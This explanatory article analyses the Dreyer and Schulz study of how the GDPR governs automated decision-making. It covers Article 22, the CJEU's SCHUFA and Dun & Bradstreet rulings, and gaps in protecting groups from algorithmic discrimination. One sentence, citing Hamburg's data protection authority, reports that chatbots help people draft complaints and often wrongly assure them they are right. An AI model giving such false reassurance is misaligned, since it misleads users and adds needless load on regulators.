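# The Dreyer and Schulz study of the GDPR and automated decision-making

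## The study and the risks it set out to test

The Dreyer and Schulz study is a legal analysis of how far European data protection law protects people from software that evaluates them. Stephan Dreyer and Wolfgang Schulz, two German media lawyers, wrote it for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation in Gütersloh. They finished it shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, began to apply on 25 May 2018. They concluded that the GDPR partly protects individuals, because it can make single automated decisions easier to understand and contest, but offers little protection to groups or to society as a whole.

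Schulz directs the Hans-Bredow-Institut for media research in Hamburg and is a director of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. Dreyer is a senior researcher at the Hamburg institute, where he studies the limits of using technology and duties to inform to steer behaviour. The two institutes carried out the work together, according to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *General Data Protection Regulation Falls Short of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, and HIIG (2018) announced the result on 17 April. The German text is Dreyer and Schulz (2018), *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?* A 50-page English edition, *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making* (2019), came out on 24 January 2019 with the added question "Will it deliver?". Dreyer and Schulz summarised the study in Völkerrechtsblog's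 *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (2019), published on 3 June with the subtitle "Safeguarding individual rights, but forgetting society".

The study is the fifth discussion paper in the foundation's "Ethics of Algorithms" project, which ran from 2017 to 2022, and the first in the series to analyse the law. Earlier papers collected international cases, examined how algorithms affect social participation and public debate, and traced where errors enter algorithmic systems and who is responsible for them.

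Ralph Müller-Eiselt and Konrad Lischka of the foundation wrote in their foreword that it commissioned the study because a company can handle personal data legally and still draw bad conclusions from them. They cited a Wall Street Journal report about Kyle Behm, a student with bipolar disorder who applied for temporary retail jobs with excellent references and did not get a single interview. A friend who worked at one of the companies told him he had been rejected because of the psychological test in the online application, and the software rejected him at every company he tried. Most rejected applicants never learn the reason. Applicants who do not understand a decision do not complain, and without complaints, discrimination against a whole class of applicants can go unnoticed.

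### The law and the software

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, which each member state had to implement through its own statute. As an EU regulation, the GDPR applies directly in every member state. Von Grafenstein, Heldt and colleagues explained in *Was ist die DSGVO?* (2018), an HIIG dossier to which Schulz contributed, that it also binds companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or observe their behaviour there. They also noted that for some breaches a company risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The GDPR places duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and gives rights to the data subject, the person whose data are processed. Germany supplements it with a Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG). A new version of that act took effect on the same day as the GDPR,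 so Dreyer and Schulz examined the two together.

Dreyer and Schulz use "algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system" to mean software that evaluates people and uses that evaluation to make decisions, predictions or recommendations. Others use the term more broadly. In *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch includes driver assistance that brakes a car in an emergency, even though it doesn't evaluate people.

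Decision support systems are ADM systems that only prepare or recommend a decision, which a human then takes. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Monitoring algorithmic systems will need more than the EU’s GDPR* gives two examples of the difference. Software that discards job applications before a recruiter has seen them decides by itself. A bank employee who consults a credit score and then grants or refuses the loan uses decision support. The difference matters legally because Article 22, the GDPR's special rule on automated decisions, covers only decisions that software takes alone. But the foundation goes too far when it concludes that the GDPR "does not apply" to the bank. Only the special rule and the duties tied to it do not apply; the GDPR's general requirements still bind anyone who processes personal data. Dreyer and Schulz themselves became more careful on this point. Their English summary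 of April 2018 described the GDPR's room for manoeuvre as restricted, while the abstract of *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making* limits the remark to Article 22.

It is also not always clear whether a system's decisions count as automated. *When is a decision automated?* opens with a British Home Office visa streaming tool that was defended as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In August 2020, before a court could hear the case, the Home Office promised a review and an end to the tool's use. The full details of the algorithm are still unknown, and applicants had no way to check the description.

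### Where the risks arise

Before turning to the law, Dreyer and Schulz condense the existing debate about automated decision-making (ADM) systems into a framework. They acknowledge benefits such as automated analysis of medical images and better forecasts of floods and air pollution, but set them aside because regulation mainly addresses dangers. They sort these dangers by the phase of a system's life in which they appear.

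In the design phase, developers choose a mathematical model and select data, which requires them to turn a social concept into something a machine can measure. They can get this wrong. An employer who wants reliable staff, for instance, might measure reliability by the length of past jobs and so mark down people who left work to care for a relative. Developers can also misjudge a system's social consequences in advance, or put short-term efficiency ahead of the question of whether the system suits society at all. Later, a user may apply the software in a field its programmers did not have in mind, where fundamental rights are at stake. Dreyer and Schulz therefore want a new assessment of consequences for each new area of use.

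In the implementation phase, an organisation puts the system to work and the data it learned from begin to have effects. The central danger is feedback. The system's decisions can strengthen a bias already in the data, and a system that keeps learning will treat the stronger bias as accurate. Statistical systems also serve unusual people badly, because a rule that works for most cases can miss what is special about one. Opaque systems leave people feeling helpless and worried about how a machine has categorised them, and controllers may pass results on to third parties for unplanned purposes. Platforms that select media content can concentrate power over public opinion in a few hands.

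The impact phase concerns the effects on society when many organisations use such systems. Dreyer and Schulz's most distinctive worry here is the "algorithm monoculture", in which one way of deciding dominates a whole field. Better approaches then struggle to become established. Worse, a person whom one system rejects has no real alternative to try. Behm's case fits this description well, though Dreyer and Schulz do not make the connection.

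These phases mark where a harm appears, which may not be where somebody made the mistake. If a developer picks skewed training data during design, the damage appears when the system is used. Dreyer and Schulz point out later in the study that a developer who has no further involvement with the software once somebody else runs it is not a controller. The party best placed to prevent a design error may therefore have no duties under the GDPR.

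### Three levels of interests and five countermeasures

The risks threaten the interests of individuals, groups and society. Dreyer and Schulz draw five countermeasures from other experts' proposals. Transparency means that people can obtain information about a system. Explainability concerns how a single decision came about. Verifiability and correctability mean that somebody can check a result and correct it, and both can apply to one decision or to the whole procedure. Diversity means using many different systems to guard against monoculture.

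| Interest | Level | Countermeasures that serve it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and personality rights | Individual | Transparency; explaining, checking and correcting the single decision |
| Fairness | Individual | Checking and correcting the single decision |
| Non-discrimination | Individual and group | Checking and correcting the single decision; for groups, the whole procedure as well |
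| Social participation | Individual, group and society | Checking and correcting systems in use; diversity of systems |
| Pluralism | Society | Diversity of systems |

"Personality rights" is a term of German law for the protection of a person's identity and self-determination, including the right to decide who knows what about oneself. Transparency serves this right directly. It serves most of the other interests indirectly, since nobody can explain, check or correct a system without knowing something about it. Dreyer and Schulz remark that people often treat transparency as a cure-all, a view they do not share.

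Two of the interests, non-discrimination and participation, apply at more than one level. Suppose that software rejects a qualified woman because it gives women lower scores. A reviewer who overturns the decision corrects the discrimination against her, but the software still gives women lower scores. To protect women as a group, somebody has to examine and change the procedure, so non-discrimination calls for measures that protect both individuals and groups. Participation, roughly a fair chance to take part in economic and social life, also concerns society as a whole. An individual or a minority can lose that chance, and a society can come to exclude people routinely.

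Dreyer and Schulz also distinguish autonomy, personality rights and non-discrimination, which are already part of fundamental and human rights law, from fairness, participation and diversity, which they see as widely shared values without a settled legal form. Public debate often skips this distinction, but it determines whether the state has a legal duty to act or merely good reasons to.

### How the authors tested the law

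Dreyer and Schulz first search the GDPR and the BDSG for legal instruments that could supply one of the framework's countermeasures, then ask which interests that countermeasure would serve. For example, the data subject's right to have a human review an automated decision lets someone check and correct that single decision, which supports personality rights and fairness. It does not open the whole procedure to examination, so it does not directly serve the group's interest in non-discrimination. Dreyer and Schulz record a gap where no instrument matches a countermeasure.

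Dreyer and Schulz based their study on legal texts because, in April 2018, no court had yet applied the GDPR. The 1995 directive and the old BDSG had contained comparable rules on automated decisions, but these had played little role in practice. Dreyer and Schulz could cite a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on credit scoring under the old act. For the new law, they relied on legal commentaries and journal articles, which disagreed on several central terms. They call the protective effects in their mapping "hypothetical" and expect supervisory authorities and courts to clarify the vague terms over time. They warn that controllers and data subjects would face legal uncertainty until then.

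The caveat applies less to the study's negative findings, which were on the whole more secure in 2018 than its positive ones. Whether an instrument protects people depends on courts reading it generously, controllers complying and people using it. Identifying a gap requires fewer assumptions. If the law gives outside experts no right to inspect a system, for example, controllers can't create that right by being diligent. A court could still narrow some gaps by reading a term such as "decision" broadly.

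### Processing data and deciding about people

The analysis distinguishes throughout between processing data, which means collecting, storing and evaluating information about a person, and making a decision, which is what somebody or some software does to that person as a result. In Behm's case, the harm lay in the rejection, which could have happened even if an employer had obtained the test answers lawfully, stored them securely and deleted them on time.

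Data protection law has always aimed partly to prevent such later harms. German lawyers call it *Vorfeldrecht*, law that applies before a danger arises. It controls the handling of data partly to protect autonomy and partly because misuse of data can go on to damage other freedoms, such as freedom of religion or expression. Article 1 of the GDPR names its purpose as the protection of fundamental rights in general and of personal data in particular. Dreyer and Schulz argue that the rules on automated decisions went further, because lawmakers moved the standard of protection from the processing to the consequences of the decision but kept the tools made for processing, such as duties to inform and requirements of consent. Nobody had examined whether those tools would work for the new purpose. Dreyer and Schulz found no systematic discussion of the shift, either in the legislative process or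 in the commentaries, and they complain that some writers use "processing" and "decision" as synonyms.

Dreyer and Schulz name no commentator at that point, so a reader cannot judge how common the confusion was. The wording of the GDPR supports them better. In data protection law, people ordinarily consent to the processing of their data. The exception in Article 22 refers instead to consent to the decision itself and does not explain how the two relate. Dreyer and Schulz conclude that a person must expressly accept both the automated decision and the use of the data, whereas for a decision support system consent to the processing is enough. If a bank relies on consent and replaces scores that its staff consult with a system that refuses loans by itself, it would have to ask its existing customers for consent again.

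## What Article 22 forbids and what the affected person can demand

Suppose a woman applies online for a warehouse job. The employer's software scores her answers and sends her a rejection within minutes. Dreyer and Schulz would check four conditions to find out whether the rejection is covered by Article 22, the GDPR's special rule on automated decisions.

Article 22 applies only if the software uses personal data, which it does here because her answers relate to her. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data. The software must also make a decision without real human involvement. It did so here, since nobody at the company looked at her application before the rejection went out.

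Finally, the decision must have a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Dreyer and Schulz do not think that refusing someone a contract has a legal effect, because companies are free to choose their contract partners and the woman has the same legal rights after the rejection as before. Hiring her would have a legal effect, because the contract would give her new rights and duties. But a rejection can affect her significantly. To judge this, Dreyer and Schulz would look at how much is at stake, economically or practically, and how long the effect lasts. Annoyance alone is not enough. Missing out on a job should pass that test, and recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble, gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a decision with a significant effect.

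If the software only ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter decides whom to invite, the software is providing decision support, which Article 22 does not cover as long as the recruiter's part is more than a formality. She must be able in practice to decide against the software's recommendation, and a supervisory authority can check whether she is. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing sets a slightly stricter test, under which the human must have the power to change the result and must actually use that power to review it. He also treats ranking applicants as decision support, unless the selection itself settles the matter. That exception could matter if the recruiter opens only the top 20 files, because the software has then in effect rejected the other 180 people. Dreyer and Schulz considered it an open question which step in such a process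 is the decision.

Dreyer and Schulz also noticed a drawback of judging decisions one at a time. If many systems profile a person and keep treating her in the same way, the effects can add up to serious harm even though no single decision is significant.

### A ban with wide exceptions

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, but Dreyer and Schulz read it as a prohibition because its first paragraph sets out a rule, the second lists exceptions and the third imposes conditions on the systems those exceptions allow. On the rival reading, a company may use automated decision-making until somebody objects. According to *The right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, member states had already split over this point under the 1995 directive, with some treating the right as a ban and others allowing automated decisions that people could object to.

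The difference matters to the job applicant because she may not know that software rejected her. If the law protects her only when she objects, it will often not protect her at all. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the highest authority on the meaning of EU law, settled the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. It adopted the stricter reading, calling Article 22 a "prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

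The first of three exceptions allows an automated decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract. Dreyer and Schulz feared that a company with more bargaining power could define the contract's purpose so that automation seemed necessary. They would therefore require a reason specific to automation that outsiders can follow, such as the need to weigh many factors using statistical experience. They rejected some lawyers' view that it is enough for both sides to want a quick contract, because a person's agreement falls under the separate exception for consent. By their standard, the warehouse employer would have to show more than that the software saves its recruiters time.

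The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law also protects the person's rights. Germany used this exception for insurance in the BDSG, which allows software to grant a customer's claim in full. Software may also grant less than the customer claimed if binding fee scales for medical treatment determine the amount, but the customer must then be able to contest the result.

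The third exception is explicit consent, which Dreyer and Schulz expected to be the most important in practice. In their view, it means the ban applies only until the person consents. An employer could ask for consent at the start of the online form. But consent has to be voluntary, and they noted that people are less free to choose when there are no non-automated alternatives. They left open what happens if somebody withdraws consent after handing over the data but before the software decides.

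Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. An automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Given Article 22's narrow scope and wide exceptions, Dreyer and Schulz expected the GDPR to ban very few systems, and they expected automated decisions to become part of everyday life.

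### When a score is already a decision

Dreyer and Schulz also wrote, in a single sentence and without citing a source, that Article 22 does not apply if somebody other than the system's user processes the data. This would exclude a very common arrangement in which one company calculates a score and another uses it to decide.

The SCHUFA case concerned this arrangement. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase any she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA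 to do more. The woman then took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the CJEU.

On 7 December 2023 the judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. This was the first time they had interpreted Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) pointed out. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. They also wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

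The CJEU's ruling is hard to reconcile with Dreyer and Schulz's remark. The two might fit if SCHUFA were treated as the user of its own scoring system, but the score would then have to count as a decision. Their account of decision support suggests that a score only prepares a decision, whereas the court expressly refused to treat SCHUFA's score as merely preparatory. Dreyer and Schulz had, however, said that the meaning of "decision" was unsettled, and the court chose a broad one.

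Whether the SCHUFA ruling applies outside credit scoring depends on how heavily the decision-maker relies on the score. A testing company that scores job applicants would probably be covered if employers rejected nearly everyone with a low score. An employer whose recruiters seriously weigh a ranking against the applications could still argue that a human makes the decision. The ruling therefore only narrows the gap that Dreyer and Schulz saw around decision support.

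The ruling also created a problem for German law. If a score is a decision, a credit agency needs one of the three exceptions, and it usually has no contract with the people it scores. The obvious alternative was a national law, section 31 of the BDSG. It requires, among other things, a scientifically recognised statistical method and demonstrably relevant data, and it forbids scores based on addresses alone. But it regulates the use of scores, not their creation, so the Wiesbaden court doubted that it could authorise SCHUFA's scoring. The CJEU added that any such law must include safeguards against errors and discrimination, must respect the GDPR's general conditions for processing data, and may not fix in advance how to balance the agency's interests against the person's. In February 2024 the German government proposed a new section 37a to cover the creation of scores as well, but the parliamentary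 term ended before the Bundestag passed the bill.

### What the applicant can find out

If Article 22 covers the warehouse employer's software, the employer has to tell applicants about it before collecting their data. Article 13 imposes this duty when the data come from the applicant, and Article 14 imposes a similar one when they come from elsewhere. Article 15 lets her ask for the information afterwards. In each case she is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and intended consequences of the processing. These duties do not cover software that only supports a decision, so an employer that uses software only to rank applicants need not tell them so under these rules.

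Lawyers disagreed about what "logic involved" meant. Some believed controllers had to disclose the source code. Others inferred a duty to use only explainable systems. More cautious lawyers thought abstract information about methods and criteria was enough, given companies' interest in secrecy. Any of these readings would have gone further than earlier German law. In its 2014 ruling on credit scoring, the Federal Court of Justice had held that people could find out which data an agency used but not how its model calculated the score.

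Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 15 gives people a "right to explanation" of a particular decision. Interpretations ranged from a right to know only the data used and some formal details to a right to the controller's reasons for the decision. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals are not binding.

Dreyer and Schulz argue that Articles 13 and 14 can only require a general description of the system, because there is no decision to explain before the employer has collected any data. The applicant should learn which data may play a role, how the software evaluates them and which results lead to which decisions. If she asks after the decision, Article 15 requires the employer to explain how the model works and how much weight each factor had in her case. The employer does not have to justify the weights or the rejection itself.

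For example, the employer might have to tell her that short periods in previous jobs counted heavily against her. She would then have a good idea why the software rejected her. But the employer would not have to show that this is a good reason to reject somebody.

Dreyer and Schulz's argument against a duty to justify decisions is weaker than their interpretation of the timing. They say that an explanation simple enough for a layperson to understand would rarely expose systematic bias, and that the reasons for one decision reveal little about others. Even if that is true, an explanation could still help the applicant contest her own rejection. Their better argument is that the text refers to the logic of the processing and does not mention reasons for the result.

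The second major ruling dealt with this question. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her credit standing as insufficient. The agency told her little about how it reached this result. The Vienna court handling the case observed that the information she did receive even suggested her credit standing was very good.

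According to the CJEU's press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Abstract information about methods would not be enough either if she still could not tell how the controller had used her data.

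What the CJEU required is close to what Dreyer and Schulz had proposed. The company must explain the procedure in the individual case, but need not prove that its criteria were good. The court tied the explanation more closely than they had to the person's ability to challenge the decision. A list of weights might not tell the warehouse applicant that two more years in her last job would have got her an interview. If she knew that, she could say why she had left early.

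The ruling also changed who decides about trade secrets. Dreyer and Schulz had expected controllers to balance secrecy against disclosure, with authorities and courts checking the result. Now a controller that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not contain a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment and the right to information in credit scoring.

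### Why information may not help

Even a good explanation does not necessarily protect anyone. According to Dreyer and Schulz, information changes what a person does only if it is available and she notices it, understands it, judges it relevant to her own values and interests, and then acts on it.

The warehouse applicant could fail at any of these points. She may never open the privacy notice, or may read that software will evaluate her answers without realising that it can reject her. If she understands this, she may still need the job too much to withdraw her application. Research in behavioural economics has long shown that people with limited time and attention often do not make the careful choices these rules assume. Pressure and a lack of alternatives make such choices even harder. Dreyer and Schulz therefore regard transparency as a largely theoretical protection and borrow the phrase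 "transparency fallacy" from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale.

The duty to inform also contains a conflict. The GDPR requires clear and simple language, which Dreyer and Schulz take to mean language the average recipient can understand. A mathematical description would be precise but useless to most applicants, while a very simple one might not be meaningful. They repeated in Völkerrechtsblog that the average user's abilities limit the depth of the explanation. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling makes it harder for companies to get by with vague descriptions, but it doesn't remove this limit. An expert who wanted to test the whole system would need much more information than the applicant receives.

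### Asking for a human

If an employer relies on the contract exception or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to at least let the applicant have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The decision remains legally effective until somebody changes it.

Dreyer and Schulz argue that the review is useful only if the reviewer has the discretion to reach a different result and knows which factors led to the software's decision. A reviewer who sees only "score: 42, reject" cannot judge whether the software treated the applicant sensibly. If the applicant explains that she left her last job to care for her father, the reviewer must be able to take this into account and invite her after all. But she is entitled only to a new decision by a human, which may be another rejection.

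It was also uncertain who could demand a review. Despite the wording, Dreyer and Schulz followed the view that Article 22(3) mainly regulates how controllers organise their procedures and does not give individuals a right they can enforce in court. Some lawyers also wanted to limit reviews to unusual cases, arguing that the exceptions that allow automated decisions would lose their point if everybody could have a review. This argument isn't convincing, because most people may never ask for one, and software can still take the first decision in every case.

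Dreyer and Schulz saw a practical problem with such a limit. An applicant who has to show that her case is unusual needs to know how the software treats usual cases, and the simplified information she receives may not tell her. She could then only complain to the supervisory authority. They suggested that the limit might instead support a stronger duty to explain, with enough information for an impartial third party to recognise an unusual case. In SCHUFA the CJEU described human intervention as a right of the data subject and did not mention any restriction to unusual cases, but neither point was in dispute, so the judgment does not settle them.

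### The proposal to reword Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law, described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The new wording would state when companies may take decisions by software alone, instead of beginning with a right. It would also allow companies to use the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision.

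The first change would matter less than it seems, since the CJEU already treats Article 22 as a ban with exceptions. The second would make it much easier for companies to rely on the contract exception. Dreyer and Schulz wanted companies to give a specific reason for automating a decision, but under the new wording the warehouse employer could argue that it did not have to show why a recruiter could not do the job.

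Member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, appear to have rejected the proposed changes to Article 22 early on. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes seemed to have disappeared from the governments' compromise text. The governments were still working on the package that spring, and a revised compromise dated 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), went to a meeting on 27 May. Article 22 can change only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on a final text.

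## Why individual rights do not reveal harm to groups

Dreyer and Schulz argue that discrimination against a whole group could go unnoticed even if every right described so far worked perfectly. In the warehouse example, the employer would tell applicants about its software, explain each rejection and have a competent person review every complaint. But detecting group discrimination requires comparing many decisions or examining the system from the inside, and the GDPR gives the people affected no right to do either.

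### An illustration with two districts

The figures in this example are invented. The employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts, North and South. Its software invites 300 people from North and 150 from South to an interview. The invitation rates are 30 per cent and 15 per cent, so an applicant from South is half as likely to get an interview as one from North.

The woman who applied for the warehouse job lives in South, where the software rejected 850 people. She asks for an explanation and gets a complete one. She scored 42 points and needed 50. She lost 12 points because her last job was short, and two more years in it would have got her an interview. This explanation is true and useful to her, but it does not mention her district, because the software does not use addresses. Suppose a large factory in South closed three years ago and many people there have had only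 short jobs since. The rule about short jobs then lowers scores in South much more than in North, and she cannot tell this from her own score.

She could ask other applicants about their results, but she would learn little. If she found ten from each district, about three from North and one or two from South would probably have been invited, a difference that could easily be chance. Even all 850 rejected applicants from South together could not work out the ratio without knowing how many people had applied and how many had been invited in both districts. The employer has those figures, but Article 15 entitles each applicant only to information about her own data.

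Human review doesn't solve the problem either. If 20 rejected applicants from South ask for a review and all 20 get an interview, invitations rise to 170 and the ratio to 0.57. The software will still apply the same rule to the next 2,000 applicants.

The gap alone does not prove discrimination. The law professor Borges, in *Potenziale von Künstlicher Intelligenz mit Blick auf das Datenschutzrecht*, defines discrimination as an unjustified disadvantage based on a characteristic that the decision-maker may not use, and warns that proving it can require complex legal analysis. Living in South is not normally such a characteristic. But if most people in South belong to an ethnic minority, the gap could indicate indirect ethnic discrimination. Somebody should then ask whether the length of a person's last job predicts how well she will work in a warehouse. But outsiders have little reason to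 ask while only the employer can calculate the two rates.

### What the rights leave out

The information that applicants receive is both too narrow and too shallow to reveal harm to groups. According to Dreyer and Schulz, the employer need not disclose the source code, how different algorithms are combined, or the system's possible social side effects. A statistician could use such details, but the GDPR gives independent experts no right to examine the system, a point Dreyer and Schulz repeated in Völkerrechtsblog.

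Some harm does not show up even in one company's complete records. Suppose five employers in the region each invite 15 per cent of applicants from South. If their decisions were unrelated, an applicant from South who applied to all five would have a 44 per cent risk of five rejections (0.85 to the fifth power). If all five used the same software and it gave her the same score each time, one rejection would mean five, and the risk would be 85 per cent. Each employer's invitation rate is 15 per cent in both situations, so an inspector who examined only one employer would see no difference.

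This is the "algorithm monoculture" that Dreyer and Schulz fear. They conclude that instruments built around individual rights can neither detect nor reduce it. They also think a system that reinforces gender stereotypes, or even systematic racism, falls outside the GDPR and the BDSG if no identifiable individual is affected.

### Duties that cover the whole system

Controllers also have duties that concern the whole system. Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means the employer must consider data protection from the earliest planning stage and keep doing so once the software is running. It might collect less data, replace names with codes, train its staff or bring people from several disciplines into the project. How much it must do depends on the risks, the type of processing and the cost. The old BDSG contained a similar principle, but companies did not risk a fine for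 ignoring it.

Article 30 requires the employer to keep a record of processing activities, which sets out what data it uses, for what purposes and who receives them. The record at least documents that the scoring exists.

Article 35 requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before using software to evaluate people systematically and basing decisions with serious effects on the results. The company must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and plan measures against them. This duty applies whether or not the software decides alone, so it can apply even where Article 22 does not.

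A data protection officer advises the company and monitors its compliance from within. Article 37 does not require one merely because a company automates decisions, but section 38 of the BDSG requires one whenever a company must carry out an impact assessment. According to HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), the annual report of Hamburg's supervisory authority, Germany's federal and state governments plan to abolish this provision as part of an effort to cut bureaucracy.

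Dreyer and Schulz also say that Article 47 obliges controllers of ADM systems to adopt internal data protection rules. This greatly overstates the article's scope. Article 47 covers rules that corporate groups can adopt to transfer data to their members outside the EU. A warehouse company that operates only in Germany does not need them.

The other duties can help the people in South even though they are not designed to protect groups. The employer holds all 2,000 results and could compare the districts in minutes. It has a reason to, because one bad rule can violate the rights of hundreds of individuals. A cluster of contested decisions from South might alert it to the problem. Dreyer and Schulz accept that controllers can discover errors affecting whole groups this way.

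But the employer carries out the assessment itself. It decides whether to compare districts, how large a gap to tolerate and whether to change the software, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the assessment. Since the assessment concerns risks to individuals, an employer could carefully check data security, deletion periods and the review procedure without ever calculating an invitation rate.

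### What the authorities can examine

The GDPR allows supervisory authorities, unlike other outsiders, to examine a whole system. Under Article 58 they can order a controller to supply information, carry out audits, obtain all the personal data they need for their work, and enter business premises to inspect equipment. They are not limited to an explanation that a layperson would understand, or to the data of one applicant. An authority could demand the software, the impact assessment and all 2,000 results, and calculate the ratio of 0.5 itself. Dreyer and Schulz expected the possibility of such an audit to make controllers take their internal duties more seriously.

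These powers make some of the study's conclusions look too strong. Dreyer and Schulz write that the GDPR doesn't let outsiders examine a system's internal logic to establish structural discrimination. That is true for researchers, journalists and campaign groups, but not for the authorities. In their Völkerrechtsblog summary, Dreyer and Schulz also limit audits to protecting individual rights, but in the full study they argue that an authority can take the group into account when it audits a system, because systematic discrimination violates the rights of many individuals.

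The mandate is a more serious obstacle when the harm affects society as a whole. An authority that found five employers using the same software could warn the public, since informing people about risks is one of its tasks. But it could not order one of them to buy a different product just to increase the diversity of software in use.

The other limit is the authorities' capacity. In 2018 Dreyer and Schulz left open whether the authorities could put enough pressure on controllers, as some were already stretched. Their workload has since grown. In Hesse, whose commissioner had refused to intervene further in the SCHUFA case, complaints rose by 58 per cent in 2025, from 3,839 to 6,070, according to HBDI's *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025). Complaints about credit agencies more than tripled to 1,613, and those about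 employee data rose from 287 to 525. The authority's staff numbers had not changed in recent years.

Other authorities are in a similar position. Complaints rose by more than 60 per cent in Hamburg. In North Rhine-Westphalia they rose from 7,539 to 12,592, according to heise online's *NRW Data Protection Officer warns against data usage at any cost*, and in Baden-Württemberg by over 90 per cent, according to its *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*. Hesse's commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel, expects to have to set priorities and take longer over cases. Austria's authority had 58 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €6.1 million, which was expected to fall to €5.9 million in 2026, according to E+H's *Data Protection Supervision 2025*.

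These figures measure workload, so they don't show how often authorities inspect whole decision systems. Weak complaints may also account for part of the increase. HmbBfDI observes that chatbots help people write complaints and often wrongly assure them that they are in the right.

More complaints could help groups, because authorities depend on affected people to tell them where to look. Hamburg's authority says that unremarkable cases often reveal systematic problems when it considers them together. It recently imposed a six-figure fine on a company that kept mishandling customers' requests for information. Those customers could see that something was wrong, but the applicant from South does not know that her district has done worse, so she has no reason to complain. An authority would probably have to audit the employer on its own initiative to find the gap, and rising complaints leave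 less time for such audits.

### More hopeful readings

Some lawyers think the GDPR can do more for groups. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) bases this view on Article 22. Where the article allows an automated decision, it requires "measures to safeguard the data subject's rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". Human review and the right to contest the decision are the minimum. Djeffal concludes that controllers must assess all the positive and negative effects of a system and design it accordingly, and that for new technologies this can require more than an Article 35 assessment.

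On Djeffal's reading, the right safeguard depends on the system. If a tax office explained how its software detects fraud, people could learn to evade it, so independent oversight might protect taxpayers better than transparency. Djeffal also thinks the wording is open enough to include group rights when members of the group are affected, and criticises Dreyer and Schulz for overlooking this possibility.

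The criticism is partly fair. Dreyer and Schulz do discuss the requirement, and they accept that it can lead a controller to correct a whole procedure. But they treat it as protection for individual users and do not explore how much controllers might have to do to meet it. The SCHUFA ruling gives Djeffal some support, since the CJEU insisted that national laws permitting automated decisions include safeguards against discrimination. If Djeffal is right, the warehouse employer may have to compare invitation rates before it uses the software, and deal with any unjustified gap. Even so, the employer would make the comparison itself, and independent experts would gain no right to check for discrimination. Djeffal's reading also does not help if a recruiter makes the final decision, because Article 22 then does not apply.

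Another argument is that the GDPR's general aim of protecting fundamental rights also covers non-discrimination. Dreyer and Schulz accept this, but they do not think the GDPR automatically protects every other right as fully as the right to data protection. Some rights, such as freedom of information, can conflict with data protection.

Borges takes a middle position. He finds no independent ban on discrimination in data protection law, but he does find indirect protection. A company normally has no legitimate interest in processing data in a way that leads to unlawful results, so it cannot use legitimate interest as its legal basis under Article 6. The strict rules on sensitive data also help to prevent discrimination. This protection depends on another law forbidding the discrimination. Germany's equal treatment act covers employment, so it could help the applicants from South if the gap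 amounted to ethnic discrimination, but it does not apply to most other private transactions.

Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* describes courts and authorities applying the GDPR's principle of fairness to prevent discrimination, and using protections well beyond Article 22. This weakens the claim that the GDPR has little to offer groups, but it does less to answer the study's point about detection, because a court can apply the principle only after somebody has found evidence of unequal treatment.

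None of these readings solves the problem of the five employers with the same software. Each employer could assess its own system thoroughly, find no unlawful discrimination and continue to use it, while all five kept rejecting the same people.

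## The study's recommendations, their reception and later law

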